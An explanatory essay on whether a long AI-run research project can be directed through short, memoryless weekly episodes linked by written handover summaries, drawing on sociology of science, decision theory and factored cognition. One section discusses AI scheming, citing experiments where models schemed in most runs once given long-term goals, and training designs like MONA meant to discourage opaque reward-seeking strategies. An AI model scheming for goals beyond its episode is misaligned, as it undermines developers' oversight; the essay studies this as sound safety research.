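# Can research taste and project direction be supplied episode by episode?

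## What does it mean to direct research episode by episode?

AI research assistants are systems built on large language models that do parts of a scientific project, such as reading papers, proposing experiments, writing and running code, and interpreting the results. Developers now want them to take on projects that last for months. Some proposals for making these assistants safer would limit a model to short runs with no memory of earlier ones, so the project's continuity would have to come from written notes and the people in charge. This restriction may make long projects harder to direct, since somebody has to decide what to test, when to give up on an idea and where the project is heading. It is an open question whether a series of short runs can supply that direction, or whether good judgment about a project has to build up in one agent that stays with it throughout.

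### A six-month project in weekly runs

Suppose a laboratory hopes to build a lie detector for language models, using a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations and flags answers the model has reason to think false. It assigns the work to a second AI model, the AI researcher, in twenty-six weekly runs over six months. On the Monday of week nine, the AI researcher receives two pages describing the goal, what earlier weeks tried, and the results. It works until Friday and leaves behind code, results and notes. The software then clears everything else, and in week ten the same AI researcher starts again from a new two-page text.

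Each of these weekly runs is an *episode*, a bounded run of a model from its first input to its last output, after which the software discards its working context (the text the model can read and build on while it works). A *fresh-context model* begins an episode with only its training and what it receives in writing. The *project record* is everything the project has written down, including logs, code, results, notes and decisions. The two pages on Monday morning are a *handover summary*, a short text drawn from that record that describes earlier episodes for the model running the next one. The alternative is a *persistent agent*, which carries its own working context or learned changes through the whole project. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, defines an episode more broadly, as one complete attempt at a task, which would make the entire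 six months a single episode.

Similar arrangements already exist. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote in a 2025 post quoted by VentureBeat that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before." Harvard Agentic Science, a guide for researchers, recommends opening a fresh session for each task over prolonging one conversation. The closest real counterpart to the probe project is in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, where Mishra-Sharma (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write a cosmology program over a few days. The model kept a progress file as its long-term memory between sessions, including a list of failed approaches and why they failed. One sample entry identifies a numerical solver that could not handle the equations and the solver that replaced it. Mishra-Sharma warns that without such entries, later sessions will try the same failed approaches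 again.

His project, however, had an established program that already computed the right answers, and he had set a target of agreeing with it to within 0.1%. He had therefore settled most of the direction before the first session began. The probe project has no such reference, and nobody knows in advance whether the kind of lie detector the laboratory wants can work at all.

### Three places where judgment can be kept

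Chen and colleagues sort research on agent memory by whether information is stored in the live context, in an external store, or in the model's weights, which are the numerical parameters learned in training. This division helps show what the week-nine model lacks.

In the probe project, the weights hold what the model learned before the project began: statistics, the published work on probes, common mistakes in building and testing classifiers, and perhaps some sense of which experiments are worth running. That sense is *general judgment*, the part of research skill that applies across projects. The laboratory loads the same weights in week one and week twenty-six. The working context holds the forty logs the model read on Tuesday, the plot that looked slightly wrong, and the explanation it considered and dropped on Wednesday. The written record holds whatever the model wrote down before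 Friday evening.

Of these, the end of an episode erases only the working context. The record survives, and so do the weights, but the laboratory does not train the model during the project, so nothing the project teaches can enter the weights. Suppose the model discovers in week six that one dataset contains hundreds of wrongly labeled answers, or that the probe's accuracy swings with the random seed. This is *project knowledge*, which a model can acquire only by working on this particular project. It reaches week seven only in writing, whereas a persistent agent could simply remember it.

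So the dispute is narrower than the phrase "no memory" suggests. General judgment carries over from week to week automatically. The remaining doubt is about project knowledge that is hard to put into words, which philosophers call tacit, and knowledge that somebody wrote down but that was lost when the record was shortened to two pages.

Persistence also comes in degrees. A context window, the amount of text a model can attend to at once, is finite, and a six-month project would overflow it many times. In a March 2026 engineering post, Anthropic contrasts two remedies. In *compaction*, the software summarizes the earlier part of the history in place, and the same agent continues with the shortened version. In a *context reset*, the software clears the window and starts a fresh agent with a structured handoff. An agent that persisted through compaction would therefore also rely on summaries,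 unless it kept learning in its weights. Unlike a fresh agent, though, it would keep its most recent work in full.

Anthropic used resets for engineering reasons, not for safety. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it neared its perceived context limit, and resets fixed this while compaction did not. Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing this, and Anthropic dropped resets from its new system. A laboratory that wants resets for safety therefore cannot rely on engineering needs to keep them in place.

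### Choosing, abandoning, steering

*Research taste* is the ability to pick problems worth solving, design experiments worth running and draw the right conclusions from them. This definition follows Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), whose *TasteVal* tests AI models on machine-learning research problems. They distinguish taste from implementation, which is writing code, debugging it and running the experiment. *TasteVal* separates the two by limiting the tested model to describing experiments and interpreting the reports. A second model, the same in every run, does the programming.

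*IdeaTaste* (2026) uses the term differently. It measures whether models anticipate the problems and methods that human researchers later take up, and states that a close match does not by itself imply better research. A model with excellent but unfashionable ideas would score badly on this measure. From here on, "taste" has the first meaning, in which a choice can be good even if nobody else makes it.

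Directing research over six months calls for taste in several kinds of decisions, some of which depend on the past more than others. One is *choosing a hypothesis*. In week one, the model might bet that the signal for a false answer lies in a single layer of the network, or that it is spread over many. The project has no history yet, so the model relies on its general judgment and the published literature, and an episodic model should do about as well as a persistent agent with the same weights. By week twelve, the same kind of choice rests partly on eleven weeks of results, and the two may no longer do equally well.

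*Abandoning a dead end* is more demanding. A dead end is a line of work whose expected return no longer justifies the time and resources it takes, compared with the alternatives. Suppose the probe works on history questions but fails on medical ones, and three attempts to repair it have failed. Whether to spend week nine on a fourth attempt depends on its chance of success, what success would be worth, and what else could be done with the week. The weeks already spent don't matter in themselves. The chance of success depends a good deal on *why* the earlier attempts failed. If the summary records only that they failed, the week-nine model cannot distinguish a wrong idea from a right idea with a bug in the code. It may then drop the line too early or attempt a fourth repair that has little chance of working.

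Directing research also includes *steering a long agenda*, which means deciding the order and purpose of many weeks of work. The model may have to spend a month on a cleaner dataset that won't be useful until week twenty, or turn the project from building a detector to explaining why detectors fail. No single week's results can settle such decisions, and sensible choices each week can still add up to a project without a clear direction. Chen and colleagues call the necessary quality *coherence*, meaning that an agent's actions stay consistent with one evolving picture of the goal and the plan. On its face, the episodic arrangement is weakest here, because every model after the first inherits a plan whose reasons it knows only from the notes.

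### Why anyone would accept the restriction

The main reason is a worry about *scheming*, which means behaving well in order to gain power later for goals the developers did not intend. A model that cares only about the present run has little to gain from scheming. In his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether training on longer tasks makes longer-term goals more likely. If a training episode lasts a month, training penalizes a model for ignoring what its actions lead to a month later, but it does not directly reward caring about the next century. Carlsmith still thinks longer episodes make goals that extend past the episode at least somewhat more likely, because the model practices reasoning about distant consequences, a skill a schemer could use. He admits that a further part of his intuition is very hazy. Experiments in *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues,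 2026) offer some indirect support. When the instructions to several older models included an explicit long-term goal, scheming rose from 22–32% of runs to 74–81%, though the researchers had selected these scenarios because at least one model schemed in them.

Carlsmith defines the "incentivized episode" as the stretch of time that training directly pressures a model to care about, which may differ from the length of its runs in deployment. A lab could train a model on the outcomes of year-long projects, then deploy it for a week at a time. The weekly resets would clear its context but leave the goals in its weights unchanged. This distinction is important for the probe project because the safety argument requires episodes to be short in training as well as in deployment.

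Short training episodes also have a practical advantage. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, points out that rewards which arrive only at the end of a long project are slow to collect and scarce. A laboratory cannot run thousands of six-month projects to completion just to learn which habits work, but it can grade each week's work on whether it seems likely to help the project. *MONA* (2025) turns this into a training method. The reward for an action is the sum of an immediate part, *r*<sup>I</sup>, and an approval part, *r*<sup>A</sup>, which is an overseer's estimate of how far the action improved future prospects. Training optimizes the model only for the reward on the current step, so later outcomes do not affect how an action is reinforced. An opaque multi-step trick earns no extra approval from an overseer who cannot see its point, so training does not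 encourage it.

Carlsmith sees a hazard in nearly the same method. If people grade short-term behavior by the long-term results they expect from it, they may teach the model to pursue those results for their own sake, which is a goal beyond the episode. An overseer's forecast is also noisier than the real outcome, so it is less useful for distinguishing the intended goal from a similar one. The two arguments are compatible, because *MONA* addresses which strategies earn reward, while Carlsmith addresses which motive a well-rewarded model ends up with. Given this hazard, short episodes lower the risk of scheming but don't rule it out.

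Whether a model with only short-term goals could do useful research is a separate question. In *How useful for alignment-relevant work are AIs with short-term goals?*, another section of the 2023 report, Carlsmith considers alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. He thinks models could do much of this work by writing papers under fairly short-term supervision, suggesting and running relatively brief experiments, looking for bugs, or testing a system's security. Such tasks, he writes, naively "don't seem, to me, to require especially long-term goals."

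Carlsmith then raises an objection to his own view. Some of the necessary work may be both long-term and beyond what humans can do unaided, so it might require a superhuman system aimed directly at a distant goal, which is what safety researchers fear. He gives this objection some weight, though less than its best-known proponents do, because recognizing a good proposal can be easier than producing one. In his example, a person wants to make a billion dollars, legally and ethically, by the end of next year but has no idea how. An AI suggests next steps and aims only for the reward for each suggestion. If the person can recognize good steps, the AI's best route to reward is to supply them, and the steps lead to the billion. He remarks that such an AI may be best thought of as "a succession of distinct agents", which describes the twenty-six weeks of the probe project rather well. If the person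 judges badly, the likely result is a series of plans that look good but don't work, rather than plans for taking over. For a laboratory, that failure would be much safer, but it would still mean half a year of plausible, useless research.

Carlsmith leaves several worries unresolved. The important tasks may be too hard even to check, developers may lack the control over a model's goals that the method requires, and someone could fairly easily turn a powerful short-term system into a dangerous long-term one. The method may also be less competitive than training models on long horizons, which he thinks people might well do anyway.

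Moreover, his argument is about goals and barely addresses memory. A model could remember all six months and still aim only for Friday's grade, while one that forgot everything each weekend could still pursue an aim fixed in its weights or picked up from the notes. In the billion-dollar example, a person is present from beginning to end, remembers what has failed, and judges every step in that light. If nobody at the laboratory does this for the probe project, the judgment has to come from the weights and the written record.

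## Why might good direction need an agent that persists?

Some people doubt that trained weights and a written record are enough to direct a long project. Their reasons come from the sociology of science, everyday use of language models, the advice scientists give one another and the economics of research funding. Most of them were writing about humans, so applying their arguments to the probe project takes some care. An argument counts against weekly runs only if it identifies something useful that the AI researcher has on Friday afternoon and can't recover from the weights or the record on Monday.

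### Knowledge that nobody writes down

The physical chemist Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." A person can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say what distinguishes it. If part of a researcher's skill is tacit in this way, a longer handover summary will not convey that part, because the writer cannot state it.

The sociologist Harry Collins supplied the best-known laboratory case. Early in 1970 a Canadian defense laboratory, which he calls Origin, announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had got one to work much above half that pressure. This TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric") laser sent electrical pulses across the gas that were too short for an arc to form. It was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few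 days. By the summer of 1971 seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins interviewed all seven and the North American laboratories from which the technique had spread.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that had a working laser. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

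Secrecy explains only part of this, because the source laboratories did not know which details mattered. A spokesman at Origin said that only his previous experience let him see why another laboratory's laser worked. That laser depended on the inductance of the transformer, which people then thought insignificant. Laboratories could also insist on details that did not matter. One supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried to follow the equations could not overcome the difficulties. But another British group had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group had built one with lengths of aluminum banister rail.

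Something similar could happen in the probe project. The probe might work only because of the order in which the code shuffles the training examples. If nobody suspects this, nobody will mention it in a summary.

The two cases differ, however, because the British physicists had to build a second laser, whereas the week-ten model inherits the same code, data and settings on the same machines. A detail that nobody has noticed therefore keeps having its effect until somebody changes it. A model writing for its own successor also has no competitive reason to withhold information. Collins says that at least the early TEA articles were meant to do little more than claim priority, and that competing laboratories answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. He adds that the laser case probably suits his thesis unusually well, because the field was new and much of the skill was embodied in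 visible hardware.

The readers also differ. The go-betweens failed because they lacked the craft, but the week-ten model has whatever craft the week-nine model got from training. In *Physics Today*'s *Q&A* (2021), Collins says science is more like learning a language or a culture than passing on separate pieces of information. A language model has at least read a great deal of what that culture has written. Collins would probably not accept this reply. According to Taber's review of his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, he came to believe that society as a whole holds an important kind of tacit knowledge, and he thinks machines cannot draw on it as people do. But if he is right, a persistent agent would lack that knowledge too, so his objection does not favor persistence.

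One part of the laser story does count against weekly runs. Scientists often visited a successful laboratory, failed in their own attempt, and then made more visits and telephone calls. Even when a later article gave scale drawings and part numbers, an American laboratory that planned to follow it first called the authors to check the tolerances, and after the call decided to machine the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminum. The week-ten model can search the record, but it can't consult the week-nine model, because the working context that held that model's half-formed suspicions no longer exists. Research on factored cognition, which divides a large problem among workers who each see only a small piece, may help show how much of this loss better writing could make up.

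### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) bases his argument on his own attempts to use language models. By June 2025 he had probably spent more than a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks. His main complaint was that they did not improve, while his human editors had become extremely good by noticing many small things about what he and his audience liked.

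To explain the difference, he imagines teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student makes one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. No student learns to play this way, however carefully the teacher revises the notes.

Patel did see models learn within a session. When he wrote an essay with one, its first few paragraphs would be bad, and he would rewrite them. The model would then begin to make good suggestions, but it would lose this feel for his style by the end of the session. Summaries did not reliably preserve what a model had learned. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would often undo an optimization they had worked hard on together because the summary of their earlier conversation left out the reason for it.

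That last example involves compaction, so it counts against a persistent agent that relies on summaries as much as against weekly runs. Writing down the reasons, as in Mishra-Sharma's progress file, is a partial remedy. Patel expects summaries to be brittle mainly outside software engineering, since so much of the work in software is already text. Research on probes is closer to software than to playing the saxophone, although judging whether a plot looks wrong may fall somewhere in between.

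The saxophone analogy also assumes a beginner. A fresh-context model is more like an experienced session musician at a new studio, who needs notes on the song and the band but already knows how to play. The main general reply to the case for persistence is that a laboratory can teach research judgment once, in training, and use it in every episode afterwards. In a response to Patel's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt mentions "learn once deploy many" as one way for AI systems to make up for learning less than people do from each example.

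Patel has since criticized a version of this strategy in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, where he objects to laboratories "pre-baking" skills such as using a web browser or Excel. He argues that if models soon learn on the job, this training is pointless, and if they do not, then the laboratories are not close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of what people can. He points out that people do not have to rehearse every program they might one day use.

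This may well be right as a forecast about the whole economy, but it is less convincing for a laboratory that wants one skill and will use it in every project. Such a laboratory could afford expensive training in research judgment. But it could not train a model in advance to know that one dataset in the probe project contains hundreds of wrong labels, because nobody knew this before week six.

Opinions differ on how soon models will learn such things for themselves. In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI video editor would, after six months in the job, understand his preferences as well as a human editor would. In December he expected some laboratory to release a partial version of this kind of learning within a year, and human-level learning to take another five to ten years. One of the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, replied to the June essay with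 even odds by the end of 2028, arguing that automated programmers would speed up the research. Greenblatt thought the gap between models and people was one of degree. He argued that people notice whether something went well and adjust, and that reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns reward, could do the same for models, but that models were still worse at reliably judging their own success and learned less from each attempt. He also thought something other than learning on the job was holding models back on most useful tasks at the time.

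These forecasts affect how much a laboratory would give up by accepting the safety restriction. In the *AI 2027* scenario, developers fine-tune a model, first weekly and later daily, on data that includes its own work. Doing this with the AI researcher and its probe experiments would make it a persistent agent, so a laboratory committed to separate episodes would have to forgo it. The episodic model gives up rather little compared with an agent that persists only through compaction, but it could give up a great deal compared with one that learns from each week's work. Patel's argument will therefore become stronger if the technology he is waiting for arrives.

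### Taste that grows from one's own bets

In his 1986 talk *You and Your Research*, the mathematician Richard Hamming, who had spent thirty years at Bell Laboratories, asked why so few scientists make significant contributions. He recalled asking his department head how John Tukey, a slightly younger colleague, could know so much. The department head replied that Hamming would be surprised how much he would know if he had worked as hard as Tukey had for as many years. Hamming concluded that knowledge grows like compound interest, so that a person who works ten percent more than an equally able colleague ends up producing more than twice as much.

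Hamming also thought that good ideas come from the subconscious, and that a scientist absorbed in one problem day after day gives the subconscious nothing else to work on. He said that great scientists keep ten to twenty important problems in mind and drop everything else when a new idea bears on one of them.

A weekly reset seems to interrupt all of this, and research on taste suggests a more specific problem with delayed feedback. Olah (2021) notes in *Research Taste Exercises* that it often takes months to find out whether a research idea was any good, so researchers get feedback on their taste only a few times a year. Olah, known for work on the inner workings of neural networks, uses "taste" to mean roughly the choice of good problems, which is narrower than the definition used so far. In the probe project, a model might choose a hypothesis in week nine and get the decisive result in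 week fourteen. The model that reads the result will not remember choosing the hypothesis or how confident it was.

Olah's exercises, however, are mostly ways for researchers to learn from ideas they haven't carried out themselves. He suggests asking a respected mentor to rate a list of ideas from one to ten, then discussing the disagreements. He also recommends watching what happens when other people try ideas the researcher has had too, and reading the history of science to see why some researchers pursued directions their contemporaries ignored. He says such feedback is usually worse than carrying out the idea, but there can be orders of magnitude more of it. Training could do the same for a model on a much larger scale by having it predict the outcomes of thousands of finished projects and correcting it each time. A model can therefore develop general judgment from choices paired with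 their outcomes before the probe project starts.

The quality of this substitute feedback remains a weak point. A model that learns from a mentor's ratings will learn the mentor's blind spots too. In a comment included on Olah's page, the machine-learning researcher Christian Szegedy says most of his research errors came from listening to the criticisms of mentors he respected. Olah sees much truth in this but warns about survivorship bias, since people who ignored good advice and failed are less likely to be giving advice.

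Olah also says that nobody has taste in a vacuum, and that theoretical knowledge has to go with what he calls research intimacy, which comes from hands-on work. Some of that intimacy is specific to the problem. The AI researcher can regain part of it by handling the data and rerunning a few experiments, but it will have to spend some of each week doing so. A persistent agent would need to do this less often.

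Much of what Hamming admired can also be preserved in writing. A list of twenty important problems fits on half a page. The week-nine model can record what result it expects and how sure it is, and the week-fourteen model can compare that prediction with the outcome. Even a researcher as persistent as Darwin needed written records. Hamming himself mentions that Darwin made a point of writing down every piece of evidence against his beliefs, because he would otherwise forget it.

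### Room to fail early

A long agenda needs a funder who will keep paying for it before it works. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) studied how much this matters in the life sciences by comparing two American funders. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, tolerates early failure, rewards long-term success and lets its investigators change direction. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) came with shorter review cycles, deliverables fixed in advance and renewal rules that penalized failure.

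HHMI appoints people who are already successful, so a simple comparison would overstate its effect. The three economists chose as a control group NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. They weighted this group to resemble the HHMI appointees, then compared how each group's output changed after appointment. Judging by the control group, HHMI investigators published about 39% more papers than they would have otherwise, and about 96% more papers in the top one percent by citations. They also produced roughly a third more flops, meaning papers cited less than the scientist's own least successful earlier work. This increase in both great successes and failures is what one would expect if the investigators were taking bigger risks.

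HHMI did not choose its investigators at random, and an appointment brought prestige and generous funding as well as patience. The study therefore cannot show how much of the difference came from patience alone. Still, its results should worry the laboratory, because an AI researcher that has to show progress every Friday may prefer small, safe experiments to slow work on a cleaner dataset.

Both groups of scientists, however, kept their memories from one year to the next and differed in how their funders treated them, so the study does not isolate the effect of memory. A laboratory could be just as patient with a series of fresh models, for example by setting aside weeks nine to twenty for the dataset and telling each model that nobody expects a better probe before then. The approval reward in *MONA*, which depends on an overseer's estimate of future value, could also give full marks to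 an experiment that failed but ruled something out. The overseer would need research taste to tell useful failures from useless ones. The HHMI result therefore supports patient evaluation, and it applies equally to a persistent agent that is graded every week.

### What persistence costs

An agent that remembers its own choices may also become attached to them. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) had 240 business students play an executive who divides research and development money between two parts of a company. Some students made the first investment and then learned how it had turned out, while others took over after someone else had made it. When the first choice was failing, the students who had made it put more new money into it than those who had taken over.

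The students who took over are the closest thing in this experiment to a fresh-context model. They knew of the losses from a written account and had no decision of their own to defend. According to Simonson and Staw (1992), the mechanism researchers have most often proposed is self-justification. People who feel responsible for earlier losses invest more to show that they were right. A less emotional process may also contribute. Staw (1981), in *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action*, points out that further investment often could recover the loss, so each setback becomes a reason to commit more.

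The evidence for this effect is weaker than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two attempts to repeat Staw's experiment; one failed and the other had mixed results. It is also unclear whether a language model has anything like a reputation to protect, although a long context full of arguments for one plan might influence it in a similar way. Experiments can measure this influence directly by varying how much history a model is given.

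Olah lists attachment to one direction among the common failures of research taste. He suggests setting aside a week or two, every year or two, to list the most promising alternatives and ask what one would work on if starting from scratch. The AI researcher starts from scratch every Monday, which is probably far too often for a six-month agenda, because a model that reopened every decision each week would finish very little. The weekly reset also removes only the attachment held in the working context. If the week-eight model argues for its plan in its summary, the week-nine model inherits that argument without the experience that might have led it to doubt the plan.

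Persistence can also hold back a whole field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin examined what happened after 452 eminent life scientists died while still active. The scientists' former collaborators published less in the affected fields, while people who had never worked with them published roughly 8% more. The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier literature and were unusually likely to become highly cited. The economists conclude that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leader who was still active.

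A weekly reset is not much like the death of a star scientist. The newcomers who entered a field after such a death brought different knowledge, while the week-ten model has exactly the same weights as its predecessor and will tend to find the same ideas attractive. The star-death study is a reason for the laboratory to have a different model or an outside researcher review the project from time to time, since clearing the same model's context would not have the same effect.

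### General judgment or project knowledge?

The saxophone example and the scarcity of feedback on research bets mainly concern how a researcher develops good general judgment. If training has not supplied that judgment, a persistent agent with the same weights also starts without it, and six months on one project would give it only a handful of its own bets to learn from. Resetting the agent every week would barely worsen this problem. The HHMI comparison concerns the patience of whoever funds and evaluates the research, and a laboratory can be patient whether or not its agent is reset.

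Only the arguments about project knowledge count against working in episodes, and they involve different kinds of loss. Written notes can preserve the reason for an optimization, or the result that the week-nine model predicted, if somebody thinks to record it. Inherited code preserves a detail that nobody has noticed, until somebody edits the wrong line. Familiarity with the data is harder to hand over, and each new model has to spend part of its week regaining it. The hardest thing to replace is the perception that let the Origin spokesman look at another laboratory's laser and see that the transformer mattered. If that kind of perception comes only from months with one particular apparatus, a new model may have every relevant fact and still fail to identify which one matters.

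## Could a written summary take the place of memory?

We can use decision theory to ask precisely what the AI researcher loses when it starts on Monday with a two-page summary instead of its own memory of the project. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far, including the plots that looked wrong and the suspicions that nobody wrote down. Let *a* be a possible next action, such as a fourth repair of the probe or a month of work on a cleaner dataset. Each action has an expected value given the history, *Q*(*h*, *a*), and a director who remembers the whole history picks the action with the highest value. The week-nine model sees only the summary, *s*(*h*). Many different histories could have led to the same summary, so the best the model can do is average *Q* over those histories, weighted by how likely each one is, and pick the action with the highest average.

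Over all the ways a project could go, the model with the summary does no better on average than the director. Writing E for an average, and max for the value of the best action:

E( max<sub>*a*</sub> E( *Q*(*h*, *a*) | *s* ) ) ≤ E( max<sub>*a*</sub> *Q*(*h*, *a*) )

This holds because the director can always copy the model's choice, and for some of the histories that fit the summary, the director will know of a better one. The two do equally well if the actions rank in the same order under every history that fits the summary. It is enough for the same action to rank first under all of them.

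A summary can leave out almost all the details without losing relevant information. Suppose someone flips a coin ten times to estimate how often it lands heads. If the flips are independent and the coin does not change, the number of heads contains all the information the flips provide about the coin, so their order doesn't matter. Statisticians call such a number a *sufficient statistic*. But if the coin wears down with use, the order matters and the count is no longer sufficient. Whether a summary is good enough depends on how the results were produced, which the writer may have misunderstood.

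The inequality also assumes that both readers reason perfectly, which real language models don't. Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko (2026), in *Beyond Memory Leaderboards*, list several reasons for giving research agents a separate memory even when their context windows hold a million tokens or more. One is that models attend well to the beginning and end of a long text but lose information in the middle. A model given the entire history might overlook the one log that matters, and a good two-page summary could then lead to a better decision.

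### Two successes in ten trials

Suppose the laboratory has tried one probe design ten times, with two successes. It knows from long experience that an alternative design works 30% of the time. Trials of the two designs cost the same, and their successes are equally valuable. Before the first trial, the laboratory had a uniform prior, meaning it considered every success rate between 0 and 1 equally likely. The estimated chance that the next trial of the first design will succeed is then the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of trials plus two. This gives 3/12, or 25%, so a model given only the counts should drop the first design.

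Now suppose the log shows that four of the eight failures came from a faulty data loader, the code that feeds examples to the probe. Those four runs are not evidence about the design, so the model should leave them out. That leaves two successes in six trials, which raises the estimate to 3/8, or 0.375, and reverses the decision.

One more sentence in the summary would have prevented the mistake, but only if somebody had already found the fault. If nobody finds it until week twelve, no earlier summary can mention it, and the week-twelve model will have to check the logs to see which runs used the bad loader. So a summary may lead to the correct ranking of actions when a model writes it, but no longer do so after a later discovery. This is a reason for the laboratory to keep the full project record, however good the summaries are.

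The laboratory should also check the successes as carefully as the failures, because a model that looked for bugs only in disappointing runs would miss a spurious success. If one of the two successes were spurious, perhaps because test examples had leaked into the training data, the count would fall to one success in five trials. The estimate would then be 2/7, or about 0.29, and the alternative would be slightly better again.

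The right decision also depends on how many trials the laboratory has left. Under the original counts, the design's estimate is 0.25. If one trial remains, the model should use the alternative. If many remain, another trial of the doubtful design may be worthwhile for what it could reveal. That trial gives up 0.05 expected successes, the difference between 0.30 and 0.25. A success, which has a probability of 0.25, would raise the estimate to 4/13, or about 0.31, just above the alternative. If the laboratory then stayed with whichever design looked better, it would gain an average of 1/520 of a success on every later trial. The total expected gain exceeds the loss once more than 26 trials remain after the experiment, or fewer if the laboratory keeps revising its choice as results come in. Two models with identical evidence should therefore act differently if one has three trials left and the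 other has fifty, so the handover summary has to include the number of trials left along with the results.

### Summaries of summaries

Now suppose each week's model writes its summary from the one it received on Monday, adding the week's news, and never opens the older logs. Suppose also that 95% of the important material survives each handover. After 26 handovers, including the final report to the laboratory, about 26% (0.95<sup>26</sup>) of the important material from week one would remain. More than half would be gone by the fourteenth handover. If the last model wrote its summary from the full record with the same skill, 95% would remain.

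The figures only illustrate how the loss compounds. In a real project the loss would be less regular, because a model can copy an important warning word for word every week, and much of what happened in week two stops mattering. Writing from the full record also gets harder as the record grows, since the model must fit more into the same two pages. But a model that works from the full record can recover a detail that an earlier summary left out, which a model working only from the previous summary can't do.

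A practical compromise is to give each model a short summary and let it search the record. Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko tested something similar on published papers. They had eight memory systems retrieve material from collections of 81 and 252 papers, had models write answers from it, and scored the answers out of ten. On the smaller collection, a system called Graphiti won convincingly by returning up to 2.6 million characters of text per question. When every system was limited to about 30,000 characters, simple search over the original text scored 7.25, while Graphiti, which draws on a network of extracted facts, scored 5.27. The researchers' own system, which organizes claims and theories in layers, scored 7.19. They estimate that their scoring can distinguish differences of roughly one point, so their system and the simple search were effectively tied.

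On the larger collection, the more structured systems did better until the researchers added ordinary keyword search. Three systems with keyword search added then tied for the lead. For the probe project, these results favor keeping the original logs searchable over relying on any one way of condensing them. But each test question indicated what to look for, and the week-nine model may have nothing to prompt a search about the data loader. Sheverev and colleagues also cite earlier work in which systems with near-perfect recall dropped to 40–60% when they had to use the same facts in a task.

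### Can short-lived thinkers do long thinking?

None of this shows that anyone can write an adequate summary of difficult intellectual work. AI safety researchers have debated a closely related question in work on factored cognition, which splits hard thinking into small, mostly independent pieces.

Much of the debate concerns a proposal by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In 2016 he described an imaginary arrangement called HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person who receives a hard question can split it into easier ones and pass each to a copy of himself, who may split it again. In the practical versions, each copy works only briefly. Developers would train a model to imitate the answers of a small tree of such copies, build a new tree from copies of that model, and repeat the process. The hope is that the result would be far more capable than one person while still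 reasoning in steps that people endorse.

Ought, a research non-profit, set out to study whether such splitting works. Andreas Stuhlmüller described its approach in a 2018 talk, *Factored Cognition*. Each participant gets perhaps fifteen minutes in a workspace that contains a question and a scratchpad, and can send sub-questions to other participants. Nothing else passes between workspaces, so no unobserved state can build up over time. Short episodes are attractive for safety for much the same reason. Participants can also send a pointer to a large document, such as a book, instead of pasting it into the question. The week-nine model's access to the project record is similar.

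Stuhlmüller pointed out that participants could, in principle, carry out any algorithm this way, so if the method fails on some problem, it will be because a series of short tasks could not *devise* the right procedure. He gave the hard case of a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook. An ordinary reader would have built up concepts and rules of thumb by solving many easier problems first. A group whose members each had fifteen minutes would need to replace that gradual learning with something explicit, and he was not sure how.

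He also suggested using some of the sub-questions to ask which approach to take, and spending more of the budget on that question when the problem is hard. The laboratory could similarly devote an occasional episode entirely to direction. The model in that episode could spend its week reading the record and comparing plans for the next month instead of running experiments.

Splitting work this finely may take a great deal of labor. Christiano once guessed that a tree of people ten levels deep, in which each person works for one day and can put ten questions to the level below, might get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity. He added that most people were less optimistic. The tree would take about 1.1 billion person-days. Christiano intended trained models to imitate its answers, so nobody would have to run it in full, but the probe project has no such shortcut and must run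 each of its weeks.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted in 2018 that the tree could do such work. He imagined agents that start out knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra within a day, and then cease to exist. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that requires understanding calculus. He thought no simple metaphor could explain the method well enough for someone who didn't know calculus to use it in a design. The agents might still carry out the steps of a larger program that did understand it, but then none of them would understand what the whole program was doing, so their good intentions would not make it safe.

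Christiano agreed that splitting the work could not beat letting one person think for an unlimited time. Likewise, a summary cannot beat the full history. But Christiano expected that people who each had little time would eventually converge on good enough answers, and he thought experiments should settle the disagreement. He said his safety argument did not depend on good parts always making a good whole. He hoped to combine the agents in a way that made them more capable without introducing harmful optimization, and accepted that the plan would fail otherwise.

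Yudkowsky's example is a problem for the probe project only if the project develops ideas that a model cannot learn within one episode. The AI researcher already knows calculus from its training, and the week-nine model can probably learn the project's new concepts in a day or two of reading, since people usually learn a result much faster than others discovered it. If a laboratory spent several years building its own theory of how language models represent falsehood, a week might eventually be too short. The laboratory would then need to run longer episodes or train the theory into the weights.

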